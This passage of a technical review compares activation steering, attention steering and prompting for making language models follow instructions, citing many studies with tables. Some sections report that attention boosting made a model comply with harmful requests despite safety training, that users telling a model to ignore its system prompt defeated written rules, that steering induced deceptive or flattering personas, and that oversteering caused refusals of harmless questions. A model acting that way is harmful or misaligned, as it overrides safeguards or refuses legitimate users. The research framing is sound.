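This comparison assumes that each of the probe's AUCs pools all five types, as it appears to. If so, the probe does no better than a list of which instructions are difficult. That would also explain why it fails on new types, which such a list would not cover. To rule this out, a researcher would have to report how well the probe separates successes from failures within each type.

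Even a probe that passed this test would not show that the model knows what it will do. Heo and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, so the prompt fully determined the answer. A good enough predictor could therefore forecast compliance from the prompt's text alone. The case for knowledge would be stronger if the model used the forecast, for instance by warning the user or trying another approach.

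A probe's low accuracy is also poor evidence that a model lacks the information. Agarwal's recipe model predicted its own choice of ingredients more accurately than the best of several probes, including some that could detect more complicated patterns than a single direction.

Knowing what an instruction says is also different from knowing whether one will follow it. Heo and colleagues looked for an internal signal that predicts whether the model will follow the instruction. But a model might be likely to fail because it has misread the request. Even if the signal does predict failure, their result can't show that the model understood the instruction, which a knowing-doing gap requires.

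The four models complied with bans on specific words only 19% to 36% of the time, far less often than the models in the Taboo experiment. One task was to write a résumé for a software engineer without the words "resume", "software", "engineer" or "experience". These models are older, but the bans are also harder, because they cover words that the request uses and that nearly every answer would contain.

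To interpret the direction they had found, Heo and colleagues changed 20 prompts containing such bans in several ways and measured how the changes moved the hidden states of the two Llama models. Rephrasing a prompt moved the hidden states further along the direction than making the instruction easier or the task more familiar did. They suggest that rewording a prompt and steering may work in the same way. That is plausible, but they did not check whether the rewordings that moved the hidden states furthest along the direction improved compliance.

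### Is an instruction one direction or many?

Steering with a single vector assumes that an instruction corresponds to one direction in the hidden states. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divided the instruction more finely using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. They identified the features that switched on most reliably when the model was instructed to translate a sentence into French.

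The feature that looked most relevant responded to the names of languages and to words such as "translated". Adding it alone never produced a translation, and combinations of up to five features didn't either. About 15 features worked best, and performance declined when He and colleagues added more. At best, steering produced a correct translation in about 25% of cases and at least a recognisable attempt in about 70%. The rate of recognisable attempts was close to that achieved by giving the instruction in words, but much of the output took up the subject of the instruction without carrying it out. Some attempts, for example, announced a French translation and then gave garbled English.

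The number 15 shouldn't be taken literally, because sparse autoencoders tend to split one concept into several features. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by patching hidden states directly. They gave OLMo-2 models with 1 or 7 billion parameters questions such as whether a named animal can fly or what colour it is. They recorded the hidden state at the full stop that ends the instruction, before the model had read the animal's name. Then they replaced the instruction with a filler token, copied the recorded state into that token's position, and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

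A state from a single layer often did little, but copying states from two layers at once could do more than the sum of their separate effects. In symbols, if *f* is the improvement from copying the states of layers *i* and *j*, then

*f*(*i* and *j* together) > *f*(*i*) + *f*(*j*)

for the combinations that worked best. Yet a simple probe could tell from the same states which of the tasks the model had received more than 98% of the time, even across 200 rephrasings of each instruction. An instruction can thus be easy to read from hidden states with a simple linear rule and still depend on several layers acting together to have its effect. The questions needed only one-word answers, so we can't assume that limits on length or format work in exactly the same way.

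This may explain why steering at one layer works poorly. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained vectors with the same strength at every token. Compliance with format instructions was between 11% and 19% with a vector at one layer, and between 37% and 69% with a vector at every layer. Part of that improvement comes from having more adjustable numbers. But they also found that for several instruction types, pushing along one direction per layer could barely reproduce the changes that the instruction's words make, whatever the strength, so a single direction doesn't fully capture what those instructions do.

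### Where the activations come from

A researcher also has to decide which text to take the hidden states from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that using answers that display the desired behaviour, such as text full of emoji for an emoji vector, works badly. They made vectors for mentioning a subject, adopting a style, refusing and talking nonsense, and tested them in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it showed the behaviour and was readable.

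| Source text | Success with the last token's state | Success with the average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best vectors came from the model's state at the end of the prompt, before any of the behaviour had appeared. These percentages use the best settings for each source, so they overstate what a user could expect. But the prompt-only vectors also beat those averaged over answers when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another.

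They suggest that the useful signal is in states where the model is about to produce the behaviour. Answers in a consistent style also contain some of these states, since the model may be preparing for the next emoji as it writes each one. To remove this overlap, Ye and colleagues used tasks that end once the answer appears, such as giving the opposite of a word. States from just before the answer steered the model far better than averages over text that already included it.

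This matters for how we test comprehension. A model that represents a text as full of emoji isn't necessarily in the state that leads it to write more of them. Similarly, recognising that an answer breaks a rule may use different internal states from those that would prevent the violation, and a model could have the states for recognising it without those for preventing it.

A vector's effect depends on what is subtracted from the state as well as the position the state is taken from. The state at the end of a prompt also contains the question and a general readiness to answer. Ye and colleagues subtracted the state of a matching prompt that had the same final question and the same opening words of the answer, but nothing calling for the target behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 28.8% to 86.3%. Stolfo and colleagues' pairs of prompts do nearly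 the same thing, so their vectors' weak results without the written instruction probably have other causes.

### Would better wording do as well?

The experiments on format instructions compared steering with the benchmark's own wording of the instruction, which leaves open whether a different prompt could have matched the steered result. In *SAIF*, placing the instruction after the text it applied to, instead of before, raised the unsteered model's score from 56% to 75% without any access to its hidden states. Steering also worked better with this order, so a vector's advantage can depend on which prompt the researcher chose.

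*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares steering with reworded prompts, although its method increases attention to the instruction instead of adding a vector. On a version of IFEval, the plain prompt succeeded 73.5% of the time. Putting asterisks around the instruction raised this to 75.3%, and adding examples raised it to 74.8%, while quotation marks lowered it slightly. Steering reached 78.8%. Adding asterisks takes almost no effort and gave about a third of the improvement that steering did. If the comparison had included only the plain prompt, readers would have attributed the whole improvement to steering.

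## Does making a model attend more to an instruction make it comply?

Attention steering gives more weight to an instruction already in the prompt, unlike steering vectors, which add information from outside the prompt to the hidden states. If attention steering makes the model obey an instruction it would otherwise have broken, the instruction was probably available to the model but had too little influence.

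### The arithmetic

The attention part of each layer contains many heads, which work in parallel and have separate parameters. A head scores every token so far, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, just as the model converts logits into probabilities.

Suppose the tokens of "without using the word Paris" hold 5% of a head's attention, and we multiply their weight by ten, from 0.05 to 0.5. The other tokens still have 0.95 between them, so the total is now 1.45. Dividing by this total makes the weights add up to 1 again, and the instruction's new share is

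0.5 / 1.45 ≈ 34%

The share of everything else, including the question about France, falls from 95% to 66%. Some methods add a constant to the instruction's scores instead of multiplying its weights. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two approaches are equivalent. Adding 2.3 to a score multiplies the weight by *e*^2.3, which is about ten.

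### Four ways to apply the boost

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, a method that divides the attention weight of every token outside the instruction by 100, so an instruction that had 5% of the attention gets 84%. Steering selected heads worked better than steering all of them, and the best results in LLaMA-7B came from steering 50 to 100 of its 1,024 heads. To select them, PASTA first tries steering each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks. This search takes about two hours, according to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), which offers a way to select heads in one or two minutes.

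PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60.0% to 96.6%, while putting asterisks around the instruction lowered it to 18.6%. LLaMA-7B had only been pretrained, so its response to asterisks is weak evidence of how instruction-tuned models would respond.

SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, needs no search. It steers every head, but only where the instruction's share is below a target. If the current share is *c* and the target is *t*, it multiplies the instruction's weight by *t*/*c*. After renormalising, the new share is

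*t* / (1 + *t* − *c*)

If the instruction currently gets 5% of the attention and the target is 10%, this raises its share to 9.5%. SpotLight recalculates the boost for each token of the answer, so it can adjust if the instruction's share shrinks as the text gets longer.

InstABoost multiplies the instruction's attention weight by the same number in every head and layer. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) chose this number for each task by trying values up to 20.

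DIRECTER (Kang and Kim, ICLR 2026) multiplies the instruction's keys by 100. A key is a list of numbers that the model stores for each token and uses to compute its attention scores, so this multiplies the instruction's scores, not its attention weights, by 100. An instruction token with a clearly positive score then gets nearly all of a head's attention, while one with a negative score gets almost none. The multiplier therefore gives little gradual control, and Kang and Kim adjust the strength by changing how many layers they steer.

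DIRECTER also checks each steered token for plausibility. It computes the token probabilities without steering, then with it. If steering changes the most likely token, DIRECTER accepts the new token only if its unsteered probability was at least half that of the original token. Otherwise it halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If no version passes, it keeps the original token.

Because of this check, DIRECTER can change the outcome only where the unsteered model was already close to choosing something else. In our example, the ban left "Paris" about 2.7 times as likely as the best alternative. That ratio is above two, so DIRECTER would reject the alternative however likely the steered model made it.

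### How much does compliance improve?

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using a target of 10%. On IFEval, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, and the average across models rose from 43% to 51%. They describe this as an average improvement of 26%, but their published scores give a relative improvement of about 18%, and only the smallest model reached 26%.

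The baseline also looks too low. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B passed 42% of the prompts in their test but 73.5% in Kang and Kim's, although both teams had rewritten the prompts to separate the instructions from the task. Something in the first setup probably lowered the unsteered model's score. Kang and Kim's own version of SpotLight, with a 10% target, raised the score by 2.8 points, only one point more than asterisks did.

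Steering attention may help more in longer conversations. When Venkateswaran and Contractor stated five instructions once and then made five requests, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the conversation without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. In a separate comparison, repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the fall from about 20% to about 5%. They report that SpotLight was still more accurate than repetition, and that using both helped further.

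The gains also depend on what the instruction asks for. Guardieiro and colleagues compared three steering methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of answers that met each task's criterion.

| Instruction | Words alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express a given emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Answer as if seeking power or wealth | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
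| Continue a text without toxicity | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Answer factual questions correctly | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Comply with a harmful request | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |

Steering helped most with emotions, which the model could evidently express. It didn't help with factual questions, presumably because attending to "answer correctly" doesn't supply a missing fact. SpotLight also brought no improvement on instructions to be helpful or supportive. Guardieiro and colleagues did not compare InstABoost with repeated or emphasised instructions, so we don't know whether better wording would have worked as well.

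The last row shows that a gain in compliance isn't always an improvement. The instruction told the model to begin with "Sure," and answer even if the response might be harmful. Without steering, the model almost always refused, which was the goal of its safety training. The boost made the instruction outweigh that training.

Kang and Kim report that DIRECTER raised IFEval scores in five instruction-tuned models, though the gains varied widely. The average of prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy rose by 4.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.9 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and only 0.3 in Llama 3.2 1B. Marking instructions with asterisks lowered the scores of all three Qwen models by about two points, so the best way to emphasize an instruction in the prompt differs between models. On LIFBench, which places instructions in long lists and documents, DIRECTER raised Llama 3.1 8B's average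 score from 57.6 to 62.0.

In one of the paper's examples, the model had to write a song criticising "We Are Never Ever Getting Back Together" without the words "Taylor", "Swift" or "Together". Without steering, it opened with the song's full title. With DIRECTER, the chorus became "We're never ever getting over this". A lyric can continue in many ways at that point, so this alternative was more likely to pass the plausibility check than a substitute for "Paris" would be.

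According to Zeng and colleagues, attention steering can also make generation up to 2.4 times slower, because the fastest attention software never stores the full set of weights that steering methods need to change. DIRECTER works with that software and reduces generation speed by about 16%, but the first token takes just over a second instead of a few hundredths of a second.

### Oversteering

Oversteering occurs when an instruction gets so much weight that the model neglects the rest of the task. Guardieiro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B "How do you define art?" and told it to answer as if it felt sad. With SpotLight at a target of 20%, the model defined art in a sad tone. At 40%, it said it was deeply sad, in words taken from the instruction, and didn't mention art. A classifier that checks only for sadness could count both answers as successes.

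PASTA produced a similar failure in Kang and Kim's tests. The prompt asked for a blog post and told the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The model repeated the instruction to repeat, then stopped without writing the post.

Kang and Kim measured the damage by giving Llama 3.1 8B school maths problems, telling it to put the solution in JSON, and scoring the format and the answer separately.

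| | Correct format (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Instruction in asterisks | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Examples added to the prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, other tokens cut to 1/100 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, other tokens cut to 1/10 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, 30% target | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, 10% target | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 |

PASTA's strongest setting scored highest on format, but with it the model lost more than a third of its correct answers. DIRECTER avoided this loss. Adding examples to the prompt also avoided it, worked equally well, and required no access to the model's internals. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PASTA, because Kang and Kim used only ten examples per task to search for the attention heads it steers on this benchmark and IFEval.

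Ten people also rated the quality of IFEval responses to 50 prompts, judging the content and ignoring the formatting rules. They found that the model completed the underlying task 85.9% of the time with DIRECTER, compared with 84.0% without steering and 81.5% with PASTA. Writing quality was the same with DIRECTER as without steering, and slightly lower with PASTA. InstABoost modestly reduced fluency in the sadness task, scoring 1.48 out of 2, compared with 1.82 for the instruction alone and 1.04 for SpotLight.

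Oversteering can also make a model refuse reasonable requests. Venkateswaran and Contractor told models to say "I cannot answer" to questions on certain topics, but also asked harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kidnap" an audience's attention. With PASTA, two of the seven models refused every harmless question in one test. SpotLight added few mistaken refusals at a 10% target, but more at higher targets.

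Guardieiro and colleagues offer a theory of why the same boost can help or harm. They treat the prompt as a set of rules, each of which adds something to the model's internal state, with attention setting how much. Suppose *m* rules from the instruction and *k* rules from other text apply at a given step, all with equal weight. If we multiply the weight of the instruction's rules by *M*, each of the other rules loses influence, and competing text has to push harder to override the instruction by a factor of

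(*mM* + *k*) / (*m* + *k*)

With one instruction rule among 20 and a multiplier of ten, the factor is 29/20, or 1.45. The instruction's share rises almost sevenfold, from 5% to 34%, but overriding it takes only 45% more force. The benefit shrinks further as *k* grows. Because *k* includes material from the answer itself, a constant boost should protect an instruction less well in a long response.

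The *k* rules also include useful details from the user's question. A larger boost reduces their influence too, until they no longer affect the answer, as happened with the question about art. The theory relies on a simplified model of attention and was tested directly on a small network trained on logic problems. With a larger boost, misleading text had to appear more times to derail that network, while accuracy on ordinary problems hardly fell. The results from language models fit the theory but do not test its formula.

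### What a gain shows, and where more attention may not help

When attention steering improves compliance, it shows, as steering vectors do, that the model could comply more often than it did. It also shows that the instruction was available in the prompt but had too little weight to produce compliance. This is evidence that some failures occur even though the model has received and represented the instruction. However, the researcher adds information by marking which tokens are the instruction.

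Improving compliance by increasing attention to an instruction doesn't show that low attention caused the original failure, because a stronger signal can make up for a weakness elsewhere in the model. When Kang and Kim ran DIRECTER on random tokens from the prompt instead of the instruction, accuracy on IFEval still rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% when they steered the instruction. Some of the random tokens presumably belonged to the instruction, since IFEval prompts are short, but part of the gain may have come simply from disturbing the model's close decisions.

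The evidence for misplaced attention is more direct when two instructions conflict. In one case where a model followed the user over the system prompt, Zeng and colleagues found its attention concentrated on the user's conflicting text, especially in later layers. Stronger wording helped in their tests, but compliance stayed low. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised the share of conflicts in which Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt from 6.6% to 10.8%. For the 70B version, the share rose from 4.9% to 31.7%.

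Zeng and colleagues' own method, V-Steer, raised these rates to 85.6% and 92.0%. It scales the values, the lists of numbers that attention carries from one token to another, and leaves the attention weights unchanged. It enlarges the values from the system prompt and shrinks those from the user's conflicting text, so the gain doesn't show that strengthening the system prompt alone would have been enough. V-Steer also doesn't teach the model which source has authority. When Zeng and colleagues reversed it, models followed the higher-ranking of two people, such as a CEO and an intern, much less often.

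A token's direct effect on a logit is its attention weight multiplied by the effect its value would have at full attention. Suppose that at full attention the instruction would lower the logit for "Paris" by two points through a particular head. At a 5% share it lowers the logit by 0.1, and at 34% by about 0.7. If "Paris" is three points ahead, even the larger effect isn't enough unless other heads add to it. If the value from the banned word itself raises the logit for "Paris", more attention to that token raises it further.

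Later layers can also undo attention's contribution, for example if a feed-forward block pushes more strongly towards "Paris". Rana found that attention to a forbidden word is similar whether the model avoids the word or uses it, which suggests that overlooking the ban is not the main cause of these failures.

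## When do words work better than internal interventions?

The experiments so far mostly measured how much an intervention adds to an instruction. When researchers instead compare steering vectors directly with prompts across hundreds of behaviours, the prompts usually work better. The size of the difference depends on the method used to make the vector and on how specific the behaviour is.

### AxBench

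In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested ways of working a given concept into a model's answers, such as bringing the Golden Gate Bridge into the answer to an ordinary request. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts for each of the four model-layer combinations. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which went before the request. The steered models received only the request.

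A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*a*), relevance to the request (*b*) and fluency (*c*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that is full of the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the request therefore earns nothing. For each vector and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests and scored the best one on five others.

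They also tested how well each direction could detect the concept in finished text.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | – | 0.894 |
| Trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Averaged vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe recognised concepts almost perfectly, but steering along its direction hardly worked. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues picked the sparse autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, the AUC rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Detecting a concept in a model's hidden states evidently doesn't give a researcher a good way to control it.

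*AxBench* tests vectors as a substitute for words, while Stolfo and colleagues found that a vector can help when used alongside words, so the two results are compatible. The low score for averaged vectors also reflects how the researchers made them, which was to average over answers that contained the concept and subtract an average over answers to unrelated requests. Ye and colleagues found that answers are a poor source of steering vectors and that subtracting a closely matched prompt helps a great deal, so a better method might have narrowed the gap with prompting.

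### What better vectors changed

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They used a supervised method to select and label the features, and got close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. But LoRA averaged only 0.615 in *AxBench*, so matching it would still leave the features well behind prompting.

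Changing how the vector is trained brought a larger improvement. The trained vector in *AxBench* was optimised only to make answers with the concept more likely. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. It trained the vector so that adding it favoured the answer with the concept, and removing its direction from the hidden states favoured the answer without. For the Gemma 2 models, the table shows the better of the two layers. The Gemma 3 models had a different set of concepts and longer answers, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

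| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector trained on pairs | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

The vector narrowly beats the prompt at one of two layers in the smallest model, but not at the other, and it loses to the prompt in all the larger models. One likely reason is that larger models follow written instructions better, so the vector has a higher score to beat.

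Instruction tuning may also make models harder to steer. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested three steering methods on four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. In the pretrained versions, steering could make the model write about a chosen concept, but it often made the text less fluent. One model, steered towards carrots, repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." In the instruction-tuned versions, most steered answers were indistinguishable from unsteered ones, while a simple prompt worked well.

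Macocco and colleagues made their vectors from sentences about each concept, the kind of source that Ye and colleagues found weak. Vectors made from prompts did affect instruction-tuned models in the experiments on JSON and other formats. The resistance that Macocco and colleagues found is therefore probably not a general property of these models. However, a vector that works before instruction tuning may stop working after it.

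### Bans, and users who try to lift them

Prompts also do better at keeping a concept out of a model's answers, at least when nobody tries to override them. Wu and colleagues reversed their vectors and compared them with a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept. They tested both on requests rewritten to invite it. On a similar scale from 0 to 2, the prompt scored 1.297 in Gemma 3 12B and the vector 1.035. In the 27B model, the scores were 1.258 and 1.031.

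The order reversed, with the vector scoring higher than the system prompt, when the user told the model to ignore the system prompt. This test used 20 rules similar to those in IFEval, and programs checked whether the answers followed them. The prompt scored 0.427 in the 12B model and 0.275 in the 27B model, against 0.870 and 0.734 for the vector. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message didn't solve the problem. Later text can outweigh a written rule, whereas a vector acts on the hidden states whatever the user types. Wu and colleagues suggest that the prompt scored lower in the larger model because models that follow instructions better are also more susceptible to an instruction to disregard earlier ones.

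Macocco and colleagues found a related exception for toxic language. When prompts were designed to provoke toxic answers, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than a written request or fine-tuning did. Here too, the rest of the prompt strongly encouraged the behavior the instruction was meant to prevent, which may be why steering worked better. They tested only simple requests, so more careful wording might have narrowed the difference.

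### Personality traits and public figures

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, November 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, it made an averaged vector from five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, each combined with 20 questions, and added the vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The competing prompt was a single sentence, "You are" followed by a persona description. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

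| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, but it was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

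Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes dispositions but does not supply knowledge. A trait such as extraversion affects how a model says almost anything, so steering in one direction can bring it out. Imitating Marie Curie requires particular facts, such as the discovery of radium, which the vector doesn't bring up. The model must have those facts, since it scored 89.1 when prompted. If this reading is right, a name in the prompt helps the model use stored knowledge in a way that an averaged vector does not.

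Steering's small lead on personality is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score measures only how visible the trait was. Across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers averaged about 80 and 88. If the personality answers matched those averages, a harmonic mean of the three scores, as in *AxBench*, would be about 56 for steering and 85 for prompting. Bas and Novak acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may also have given caricatures higher scores. Each trait had its own scoring instructions, so a 90 for extraversion may not mean the same as a 90 for Marie Curie.

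Their most striking result was that steering raised the score for hallucination (making things up) by over 60 points more than prompting did. They take this as a sign that such failures are easy to induce. But an intervention that damages a model's answers will produce false statements even if it doesn't specifically target hallucination, and the judge could count these as successful steering.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering and prompting more fairly for evil, flattering and hallucinating personas by adjusting each vector's strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. With the same 8B Llama model and the same basic recipe for the vector, steering scored 30.2 and prompting 95.7. The near-tie on misaligned behaviour therefore probably depends on accepting much less coherent answers from the steered model.

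The paper has some reporting errors. It calls one baseline both GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and a caption identifies the other as a 70B Llama 2 model. It also reports 2,000 training examples in total, though 200 for each of 50 behaviours would be 10,000. These errors are a reason not to rely on differences of two or three points, but they don't explain the difference of almost 38 points on public figures.

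### Knowledge or precision?

Steering often did badly at making models write in capital letters, even though this requires no knowledge of the world. The difficulty may come from how precisely the behaviour is specified. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* by stating the same aim at three levels of detail. For example, the broad aim might be to sound enthusiastic, the manner to use celebratory emphasis, and the exact requirement to use the word "hooray". GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers for the behaviour, following the request and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores, from 0 to 4, for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language style.

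| | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Averaged vector | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Vector trained on pairs | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Both vectors work as well as the prompt for broad aims, but the averaged vector is no better than doing nothing when the aim is an exact word. The model surely knows the word "hooray", so it can't be failing because it lacks access to facts.

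Stolfo and colleagues made vectors for including particular words, so a single direction can sometimes be enough. They took hidden states from prompts that asked for the word, whereas the benchmark supplies pairs of answers with and without it. A word that appears once in a long answer contributes little to an average over that answer. Even a vector from a good source makes "hooray" more likely everywhere, whereas a prompt can ask the model to use it once, where it fits.

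An explanation based on precision also applies to public figures. An answer in the voice of Marie Curie needs "radium" at one point and "Warsaw" at another, so the intervention that helps changes from word to word. Bas and Novak tested only one layer and can't distinguish this explanation from their own.

### A prompt as a series of pushes

Heyman and Vandeputte describe prompting itself as a kind of steering, which makes the difference exact. Take an answer that a model wrote with an instruction in the prompt. Run the same answer through the model again without the instruction, and compare the hidden states at each token. If *h*ᵢ is the state at the *i*-th token of the answer without the instruction, and *h*ᵢ⁺ is the state with it, then

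*h*ᵢ⁺ = *h*ᵢ + Δᵢ

This is true by definition, since Δᵢ is just the difference between the two. It means that the instruction has the same effect on these tokens as adding Δᵢ to each of them would. A standard steering vector replaces the whole series of changes with one:

*h*ᵢ + *αd*

Here *d* is the direction and *α* is the strength, both the same for every token. The two formulas agree only if every Δᵢ has the same direction and size.

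But the changes vary greatly in size from one point in the answer to another. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted a small Llama model to flatter the user, the large changes came at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it. In an answer to the France question, we might expect the ban to matter most just before the city's name would appear, and hardly at all in the middle of "on the Seine".

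Suppose an instruction makes a change of size 8 at two tokens of a ten-token answer and none at the other eight. A constant change with the same average would have a size of 1.6, a fifth of what the two tokens need. Raising it to 8 would give those two enough, but it would also change the other eight by the same amount when they need no change. This would explain why a standard vector so often either has too little effect or spoils the text.

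### Training a replacement for the prompt

To reproduce this uneven effect, Heyman and Vandeputte use the same formula as in their trained vectors for format instructions, which keeps a single direction but sets the strength separately for each token. The strength varies because a token in the answer can get information about the instruction only through attention, and how much it gets depends partly on its own hidden state. So it should be possible to estimate the strength from that state.

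The vectors for format instructions were trained only to make the right output likely. A second training method adjusts the direction and the strengths to minimise the squared difference between the steered hidden states and those the prompt produces. For the personas, the researchers first removed answers in which the prompt had failed or the text was incoherent, so the replacement for the prompt was trained only on successes.

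The table shows how strongly the answers displayed the three personas, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. All the methods learned by imitation except the averaged vector.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant push, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Push set for each token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
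| Constant push, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Push set for each token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, varying the push's strength for each token helps in all three models. With a push at every layer, a constant strength does about as well. The hidden states suggest this is because later layers partly restore the prompt's uneven pattern across tokens, even when a constant push at first looks nothing like the prompt's effect. An intervention can therefore match a prompt through either token-by-token control or a push at every layer.

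The replacement can imitate the prompt closely. In the 3B model, from layer 10 onwards, its hidden states for flattery were closer to the prompt's than those produced by a different wording of the same instruction. But the constant and variable methods achieved this with quite different directions, so a direction that works at a given layer doesn't necessarily show how the prompt works at that layer.

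The replacement also beat the prompt on *AxBench*, by 0.871 to 0.731 in Gemma 2 2B and by 1.120 to 1.075 in the 9B model. Its answers contained more of the concept but were less relevant to the request, especially in the 2B model, where relevance fell from 1.760 to 1.427. On this benchmark, the replacement was trained on answers that a stronger model had written, so its lead may partly reflect those answers and not only what Gemma could already do with its own prompt.

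Written instructions still work better on IFEval. With a push at every layer, the imitation method followed format instructions between 49% and 71% of the time, while the written instruction did better in all four models, at between 62% and 86%. Training only on the output closed most of this gap. If we leave out instructions with a detail to fill in, such as the number of sections, output-only training beat the written instruction in three of the four models. Phi-3, for example, complied 78.8% of the time with output-only training and 67.6% with the written instruction. Gemma 2 9B still did better with the written instruction, by 85.4% to 78.1%, and its answers were more coherent.

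For instructions that are always the same, such as "use no commas", a trained intervention can be more reliable than the written instruction it replaces.

### Pushing only at the start

A prompt guides the answer without any further intervention during generation. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether a vector could do the same. Their method, Prefix Steering, applies the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the few that follow.

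They begin by proving that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token has the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. A head's output is a weighted average of the values of the tokens it attends to. Suppose the last token of the request has weight *a* and value *v*, and an added prompt token would have weight *a*ₚ and value *v*ₚ, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The head would give the same output without the added token if the last token had

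weight *a* + *a*ₚ and value (*av* + *a*ₚ*v*ₚ) / (*a* + *a*ₚ)

If the last token has a weight of 1 and a value of 4, and the added token has a weight of 3 and a value of 0, the altered token needs a weight of 4 and a value of 1. Both versions contribute 4 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight.

An exact match is possible only if the token's attention score can be changed without changing its value. The proof covers only one head in one layer, with all other hidden states held fixed, and shows a match with the prompt for one particular attending token. The same change still works for some other tokens, but the error grows with distance from that group. In OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts and pushes at more positions were harder to match. Several heads may need incompatible changes, in which case no exact match exists. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering and prompting are equivalent over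 a whole answer.

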